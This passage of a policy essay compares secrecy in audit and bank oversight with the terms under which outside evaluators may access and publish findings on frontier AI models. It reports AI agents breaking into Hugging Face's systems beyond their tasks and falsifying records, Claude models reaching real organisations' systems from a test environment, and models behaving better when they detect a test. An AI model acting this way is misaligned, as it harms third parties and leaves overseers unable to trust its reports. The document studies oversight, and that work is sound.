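Outsiders already struggle to interpret the published results. The largest firms' deficiencies fell so sharply in 2025 that a drop that large would happen by chance only about 1 time in 14,000, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. Publicity also works only if clients notice it. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, said he had heard that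 companies' audit committees, which oversee the outside auditor, had "tuned out the PCAOB", CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem* reported. Investors told the board that some committees don't receive the inspection reports.

### The stolen inspection list

The PCAOB has to keep its choice of which audits to inspect secret from the firms themselves. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG, another of the four largest firms, obtained this information from former and current PCAOB staff. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections. It hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him, and people still at the board later passed on more lists of audits to be inspected.

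Accountants at KPMG then reviewed the finished audits on the list again and revised the files. The inspectors would have seen better work than the firm had done during those audits, and would have wrongly assumed that its other audits were similar. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner who learned of the list reported it and the firm told the regulators. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams.

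A small sample can represent a firm's work only if the firm doesn't know in advance which files are in it. If inspectors choose 50 audits out of 1,000 and the firm has quietly repaired all 50, they learn nothing about the other 950 from a perfect result. Volkswagen's engineers similarly exploited a test cycle that they knew in advance. The public loses very little from this kind of secrecy, because inspectors can disclose what they examined as soon as they finish, and the firm can still know the standard it has to meet.

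The KPMG case also shows that a secrecy rule is not enough when inspectors hope to work for the firms they inspect. A regime also needs to restrict who can see the inspection list, record who has opened it, and make inspectors wait before they join a firm they have inspected.

### Silicon Valley Bank's secret warnings

American bank supervisors keep far more information secret than the PCAOB does. Examiners rate each bank, write reports on it and send it a list of problems to fix. All of this is confidential, and even the bank is not allowed to publish its rating.

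The usual defence of keeping bank examinations confidential is that disclosure can destroy a bank that could have been saved. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. A depositor who reads that examiners are worried, even about something minor, has good reason to withdraw quickly because others may withdraw first. Supervisors also say that banks are more open with examiners who keep their secrets.

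Silicon Valley Bank shows how quickly a bank run can happen. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of investments and a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review on 28 April and examination documents that it would normally have kept secret. The bank had failed with 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks had. In November 2021, examiners had found serious weaknesses in its plans for meeting withdrawals, yet they continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but concluded that supervisors had also failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

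The bank's central weakness was public. Its published accounts for 2022 showed that bonds it planned to keep until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value, almost as much as its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. But secrecy hid the examiners' doubts about the bank's managers and its preparations for a run, as well as how slowly the supervisors were acting, so nobody outside could press the bank or its supervisors to do better.

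A 1989 law made regulators publish their formal enforcement orders against banks, and its effects support arguments for both publicity and secrecy. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner. But publicity also frightened depositors, so uninsured deposits fell at the banks concerned, and failing banks failed faster. The law did not require regulators to publish their 31 findings about Silicon Valley Bank because those findings were not formal orders.

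The Federal Reserve's 2009 stress tests suggest that disclosing banks' weaknesses is safer when emergency capital is available. The Fed named ten large banks that together needed about $75 billion more capital, and no run followed. The Treasury had promised to supply the money if investors would not, so depositors had less reason to withdraw their savings.

It is unclear whether a 12-month rule would have saved Silicon Valley Bank. Its managers would have had a strong reason to fix the weaknesses that supervisors found in November 2021 before the findings were published a year later. If they hadn't fixed them, publication might have caused the run four months earlier. Supervisors could avoid a fixed date on which everyone expects bad news by publishing their findings after a delay of several years, or as soon as a bank fails. That would put less pressure on the bank to fix its problems quickly,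 but it would let outsiders judge the supervisors.

### The conditions for useful secrecy

| What stays secret | What it protects | When the secrecy ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a pilot who reports | A person | Only if the report describes a crime or an accident | NASA |
| The list of audits to inspect | A test | When the inspection takes place | PCAOB |
| Criticisms of an accounting firm's quality control | A repair period | If the firm has not made repairs within 12 months | PCAOB |
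| Examiners' findings on a bank | A repair period, and depositors' confidence | No set date | The bank's supervisor |

In the first three rows, secrecy protects a person, a test or a period of repair, and someone other than the audited company decides when it ends. This evidence does not support secrecy for other reasons, such as NASA's concern for the airlines' welfare. The purpose also determines how long secrecy should last. A pilot's name can stay secret permanently because readers rarely need it. A test plan no longer needs to be secret once the test is over, and secrecy during a repair period needs a deadline, as it does for security flaws.

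Bank supervision meets part of this standard, since the bank does not control the secrecy. But the supervisor does, and may also benefit from it if the supervisor was slow to act. The same was true of the FAA in Washington. Where secrecy could hide a regulator's inaction, it should end on a fixed date or when a body outside the regulator decides.

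## Deciding how much an evaluator of a frontier AI model may see

Most frontier AI models run only on their developers' computers, so outsiders can't buy one and take it apart as they can a car. An evaluator who wants to see more of a model than customers do, or to see it before release, depends on what the developer agrees to show.

### What there is to see

A language model handles text in pieces roughly the size of words. To choose the next word, it passes the text so far through dozens of layers of calculation, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer scores every possible next word, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a word. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine these calculations. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough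 computers can run the model.

Evaluators may also need access to records and people. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and Brundage and colleagues list most of what an evaluator might ask for. The table shows what each kind of material can be used for and what it could reveal.

| Material | What it helps to check | What it could expose |
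|---|---|---|
| Outputs, including written reasoning | Whether the model gives dangerous help | Ways past its safeguards, and answers for training an imitation |
| Word probabilities | How likely a rare answer is, with fewer repeated runs | The model's size and parts of its design |
| Activations | Signs of deception, or of abilities the outputs don't show | More of the design |
| Weights | Hidden triggers, and whether retraining brings out dangerous behaviour | The whole model |
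| Training data | Which dangerous subjects the model may have learned | How the company selects and prepares data |
| Logs | Whether the company ran the tests it reported | Training methods and unannounced models |
| Internal risk documents | Whether the company followed its own rules before release | Weaknesses it has not repaired |
| Staff | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Anything they know |

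The version of the model matters too. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator needs to know whether it could have written one. A company can let the evaluator find out by providing a version trained without refusals and with its filters switched off. The evaluator still sees only outputs, but this version would also be the most useful one to a criminal.

### Two scales applied to one model

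Suppose a company is about to release a model, and an evaluator wants to know whether the model could help someone break into computer networks. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access the company could give the evaluator.

- **Level 1.** The evaluator questions the model over a remote connection, reads its reasoning, switches off its filters and tries the version without refusals. The company supplies the model's standing instructions, details of its safeguards and a statement about its own test results.
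- **Level 2.** The evaluator also sees word probabilities and the filters' verdicts, can retrain a copy on examples of attack code, and learns how the company ran its tests.
- **Level 3.** The evaluator can read and change activations, and receives the company's full test reports and transcripts.

The first two levels allow at least 20 working days, a figure from the EU's code of practice, and the third allows more. In 2025, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access has since improved for at least one evaluator. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the research organisation studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how the companies used them.

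Brundage and colleagues use four assurance levels to describe how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. Applied to the same model, the four levels would look roughly like this.

| Assurance | The auditor's work | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests this model for weeks or a few months, mostly trusting the company's statements | Skills that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
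| 2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's hacking tests, interviewing staff and confirming that customers get the tested model | Undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Monitors the company for years, with power to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Adds independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

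They recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

Deep access to one model does not guarantee high assurance. An evaluator could spend a month studying the example model's activations and never learn that the company was running a more dangerous model internally. The labels are also unreliable. Word probabilities fall under the lowest assurance level but the second access level. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI, uses Charnock's three access levels but moves the model's raw reasoning and standing instructions from the first level to the second. A contract should therefore list what the evaluator will receive as well as name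 a level.

### Can data and computing power replace access?

An evaluator who can't get deeper access might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, by Goyal, Cen and Ho, describes experiments on when this works. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

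| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the gap between two groups in the model's average predictions? | Does the reported answer really belong to another input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
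| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. For the fairness task, the researchers trained classifiers with a wide range of gaps between two groups. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where predictions run from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information.

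In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer replaced the model's response to a query with its response to a similar input that it had classified the other way. The researchers scored the probe by how often it ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes that saw only the model's predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, seeing the model's raw score raised the probe's score by 0.08, seeing the internal layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved detection only slightly.

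For the lie task, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a model had to say whether a statement was true. Some of the models had instructions to deceive, but the probe had no access to those instructions. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the probes' average score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, the probes scored 0.90. With one internal layer, they scored 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. For Mistral, however, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for missing access.

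The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as feigning ignorance when a user has harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by changing the answer it gave under neutral conditions, the Llama and Mistral probes with the most data did no better than guessing. Scores on these lies were highest with access to word probabilities and fell when access to internal layers was added. The probes had probably learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive, which would not help with a model that lies for another reason.

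### What this means for bargaining

An evaluator measuring bias can give up access to the model's internals in return for more queries and computing power. That would be a bad exchange for an evaluator checking for manipulated answers, because manipulation can't be detected from predictions alone, however many the evaluator collects. That evaluator could instead ask for the activations of one layer near the output, which would usually provide most of the benefit and expose much less than the weights.

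Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such trades. They accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, but argue that hidden triggers are very hard to find from outputs, even with all the training data. The two papers are compatible if the parties agree on the question the evaluation should answer before they negotiate access.

The exact figures may not apply to a frontier model. The small classifiers took five inputs and had three internal layers. The language models were much larger, but the experiments on them used thousands of replies already labelled as honest or false, which an evaluator of a new model rarely has. Probe size is also a poor guide to how much computing power an evaluator needs to run AI agents on day-long tasks. The experiments did not cover documents, logs or interviews.

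The value of access also varied between language models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. A regulator that based its access rules on tests of Gemma would underestimate how much access an evaluator needs for Mistral. Rules based on one frontier model could likewise underestimate the access needed for its successor.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Volkswagen's defeat device had a similar effect, but a model can do this without anyone deliberately programming it to. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had rarely deceived anyone in tests. An evaluator who sees only outputs may be unable to tell whether such a model is honest or has merely detected the test, and running more of the same tests would not settle the question.

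The model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that it may be in a test, and its activations may represent this possibility even when the reasoning does not mention it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes ways to steer a model by changing its activations. An evaluator could use them to weaken that representation and see whether the model then behaves worse. But as the lie experiments suggest, a detector trained on one kind of test may fail on another. Logs of ordinary use are a useful check because they record what the model did when nobody was testing it.

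### What companies fear from evaluators

Companies worry that evaluators will let someone steal the model, leak its design to rivals or misuse what they find. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, drew on 39 experts to rate these dangers. They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Permission to read the internals brings a high risk of theft and accidental leaks. Even ordinary question-and-answer access brings a high risk that someone will get around the safeguards, and a medium risk that someone will use the answers to train a copy. The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

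One of the report's examples began with outside researchers. In February 2023, Meta sent approved researchers its LLaMA model in a form they could copy, and the full model then appeared on a file-sharing network. Most of the other examples involve employees, contractors or ordinary users. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach the restricted Mythos Preview model. Keeping evaluators out would not have prevented that breach.

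Rivals could learn about a model even from limited access, since researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's design from the probabilities it assigned to words. Records of how an evaluator got past a filter need protection too.

Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage among the security risks. Such damage can harm the company, but it's a poor reason to limit evaluators' access, because their job is to find faults.

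### METR's security incidents

METR (2026) describes two attacks on its own systems that year. METR sorts its data into four classes, from published results to companies' most sensitive secrets, such as training methods and release dates. Information barriers protect the two most sensitive classes.

In March 2026, a researcher with no access to those classes was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The AI-written application had a fault that silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that let it use an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the company had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also produces heavy use and many error messages, and the key had no spending limit. The key gave access only to public models.

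In early May, someone tipped off METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to reach frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left an internal database open to queries through its public website. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but METR had mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive models. METR took the service offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same service, but METR saw no sign that they had found it or taken private data.

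METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, and a security firm it hired confirmed its findings about the first. The March attack is good evidence for keeping data in separate classes, because one researcher's mistake exposed no company secrets. The May incident shows that the separation fails if someone puts data in the wrong place. METR already held a certificate for its security controls, so companies can't rely on certification alone. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual spending.

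Poorly isolated tests can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems while working in or with a third party's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the environment was misconfigured and let the models reach the internet. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. An access agreement should therefore specify who checks that a test environment is isolated before a model without safeguards is tested in it.

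### Secure rooms, staged access and sealed computation

The simplest protection is a secure room. During mergers, companies often let a separate "clean team" read secrets that the people making business decisions must not see. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for evaluators, who could work at the AI company's offices or on laptops it supplies and monitors. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but said it was not yet feasible. By August 2026 METR's researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they could not query the main model involved.

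Secure rooms take staff time to run, and it matters who runs them. The researchers who read Sequoia's voting machine code in 2007 used a locked room at their own university. An AI company that runs the room could watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that protect the company's secrets and also hide the tests from it.

Under staged access, the evaluator starts with outputs and receives deeper material when a test needs it or an early result is worrying. The weights can stay on the company's servers while the evaluator sends instructions to read activations or retrain a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have already provided some access of this kind by giving British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, along with the scores their filters assign. But Charnock and colleagues, writing in January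 2026, knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Companies would have to build the tools and find staff to supervise their use.

The everyday security measures in the RUSI report, which include hardware login keys, accounts that expire automatically, records of each session and access restricted to what the task requires, are much more mature. These could have limited the damage from METR's stolen key. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving evaluators access, so companies and evaluators were still deciding case by case which measures to use.

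More experimental methods hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the company. One uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner can't normally read. The company loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Everyone involved also has to be online at the same time.

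A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that could let a company prove that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large models. Both methods suit fixed tests that end in a score better than open-ended investigations, because an evaluator who receives only the agreed results can't follow up a strange answer.

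Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access. If the requirements are strict, only a few large organisations may be able to meet them, and companies would have fewer independent critics. A regime could reserve the strictest requirements for evaluators who handle model weights, unreleased models or records of successful attacks. Companies could lend smaller evaluators a secured laptop or let them work in a secure room.

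## Deciding what an AI evaluator may publish

An evaluator who studies a company's unreleased models and internal records may learn things that nobody else outside the company knows. The company will usually want some control over what the evaluator publishes, and contracts differ widely in how much control they allow.

### Five kinds of publication terms

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model better at hiding its mistakes, and the company considers the method a valuable secret. The table shows what could happen under five kinds of terms, starting with the most restrictive.

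| Term | What happens to the finding | What the term protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company approves the whole report | The company can block it | Secrets, and the company's reputation | The public sees only the reports the company likes |
| The company removes confidential details | The report appears without the method, and perhaps without the finding | Secrets | Readers mistake an edited report for a clean one |
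| The company removes details, and the evaluator adds a redaction statement | Readers learn that a missing passage mattered | Secrets, and readers' trust in the rest of the report | Readers know something is wrong but can't check it |
| The evaluator publishes after a notice period | The company has, say, 30 days to correct errors or make repairs | Accuracy, and users of an unrepaired system | The company keeps winning extensions, or the details are still dangerous when the period ends |
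| The evaluator publishes without consent | The evaluator alone decides what to include | The public's access to evidence | The evaluator reveals a real secret, and companies show evaluators less |

METR started with even less freedom to publish than the first row describes. It did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* therefore asks readers not to call that work an audit.

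A company that can only remove confidential details from an evaluator's report can't soften the verdict, as it could with editorial control. But if it removes enough evidence, readers can't tell whether the verdict is right.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. At the end of the month, OpenAI let three outside researchers start investigating the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

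The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and only seven agreed questions, such as why the agents joined the attack and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

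METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on how the report should describe each removal, and the first page included a redaction statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

The removals noted in the text include figures on transcript length and some background on how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100, so the public version paraphrases some of them and marks each paraphrase with curly brackets. Marking paraphrases this way is better than the EU's guidance for online platforms, which does not expressly require companies to label them.

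### How independent was the investigation?

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that some experts fear AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine them if there are no agreed standards and laws. The terms of the OpenAI investigation partly support this concern. OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreement ruled out any assessment of the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

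METR had published a list of questions for such investigations the day before it reached the agreement. The agreed scope omitted three topics from that list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those answers would help in deciding whether OpenAI's next model is safe.

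METR also admitted that its relationship with OpenAI had affected the report, though it stood by its conclusions. It worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. A redaction statement can't show this kind of influence, because it covers only what the company removed, not what the evaluator left out or softened.

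The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. The transcripts were too long for the three of them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

But the report disclosed a lot that was uncomfortable for OpenAI. It found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents had recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases METR found were small tests.

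METR also checked whether the data it received was complete. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts. After METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much fuller set. METR then randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the sender of each in the transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

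METR was therefore fairly free to reach its own conclusions but not to choose what to investigate. The agreed scope limited the investigation more than the redactions did. If OpenAI had given up its right to redact, readers would have learned more about how it trained the main model, but METR would still have had nothing to report on the company's safeguards.

### Redaction statements in practice

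METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which describe the dangers the company's models pose and argue that they are acceptably low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer needs the unredacted draft to judge whether the removed passages matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, also used an unredacted draft and discussed the redactions for the public version.

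METR's May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its current models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on later evidence, including its own tests.

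Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published two reviews. One assessed the report as METR had received it, and the other allowed for the expected changes. Anthropic could therefore correct its mistakes while the original criticism stayed public. By contrast, an American accounting firm that fixes its quality control in time can keep the inspectors' criticisms secret permanently.

METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew partly on non-public material that Anthropic had shared. An evaluator who has seen such material can vouch that a removal from the public report did not change the conclusions, without judging whether the removal was necessary. Readers need to know both whether it changed the conclusions and whether it was necessary, especially if the company decides what counts as confidential.

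METR used similar terms with four companies at once for its first Frontier Risk Report. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. In the redaction statement of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said that nothing important was missing apart from what the report noted.

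Readers given only a short assurance like this have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what is important. Listing the kinds of material removed is more useful. In an online comment about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the removed material included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions. Readers can use such a list to judge how much the omissions matter, since a missing extract is less likely to matter than a missing test result.

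### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

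Both companies wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before, it said, chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models work. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a test result, but the company could deal with that by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply. If it insists on approving reports, the contract should at least specify when that right ends.

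OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. These terms are close to those METR had in August. They are also compatible with OpenAI's promise of editorial independence, as long as OpenAI does not remove details merely because they are embarrassing.

Stan reports that Reuters also saw a contract, which some laboratories already use, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, at least some companies have accepted the least restrictive term in the table.

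The companies mainly worried that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but employees may say less about a problem if a colleague is listening. A ban on working for two companies could also prevent comparisons like the Frontier Risk Report, depending on whether it applied to individuals or to whole organisations. Assigning different people to each company and keeping their information apart would be less restrictive. METR already limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames (METR, 2026).

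### The first embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic named its first, the consulting firm Accenture, in September. Accenture will test new models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither yet exists.

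On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had also started work. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

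METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them and can require removals only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Examples include customers' data, confidential legal advice and information about model design (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may describe the removals publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed material.

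This last right goes further than an ordinary redaction statement. If METR can tell readers that a removal was unjustified, Anthropic has a reason to remove less. Fixing the categories in advance also makes it harder for Anthropic to invent a reason for a removal after seeing an unwelcome finding.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, which is also the largest business user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture has stronger commercial ties to Anthropic than the other evaluator does, and it will also have less freedom to publish if Anthropic's rule about approving new firms' reports applies to it.

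Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike METR, those examiners have legal powers over the companies they examine, and a bank can't turn them away. But METR can publish what it finds, whereas the examiners' warnings about Silicon Valley Bank stayed secret until the bank had failed.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers need to know how a test was run in order to repeat it, so a contract that lets an evaluator publish only the result would prevent them from doing so.

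Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. It goes further, arguing that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. AI companies could then learn from one another's safety work, which is hard to share privately for legal and social reasons, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate about safety standards. Readers could also judge how careful an evaluator was, which they can't tell from the conclusion that the risk is low.

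Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The OpenAI report described its methods but did not include the instructions the investigators gave their AI agents.

OpenAI had not announced its own plans for embedded evaluators by 19 October, but it was giving outsiders substantial access. METR's *Updates* for 22 October describe a three-week project in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

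### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

Some information is both commercially sensitive and useful for evaluating AI. A company's training methods could help a rival build a better model, but they may also explain why a model behaves dangerously. How much computing power a company uses reveals its spending and plans, but also helps outsiders predict how fast its models will improve. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

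METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how hard it can be to decide what to publish. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

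In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because METR could compare the two versions and publish the difference, readers learned that Anthropic was less sure than it had appeared.

In a wider assessment published the same day, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR had seen scores for unreleased models and internal training data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Brinsa reports that METR therefore warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

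The redaction statement was useful here because it showed that the missing evidence was important. The statement in the OpenAI report did not show this, so METR was not just repeating a standard assurance. But a reader who suspects that the true figure is 1.3, or 3, still can't check without the missing evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Withholding them for the second reason could also serve safety, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could speed up the race that worries Amodei. However, the more the evidence would help a rival accelerate, the more it probably reveals about Anthropic's own acceleration, which the public needs to know about.

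Sometimes an evaluator can publish information that bears on risk while withholding the details a rival could use. For example, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. An evaluator can report that a company's compute use kept growing at its old rate without disclosing how much it used. Similarly, METR's report on OpenAI mentioned that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which might help explain the attack but doesn't reveal how to train a model.

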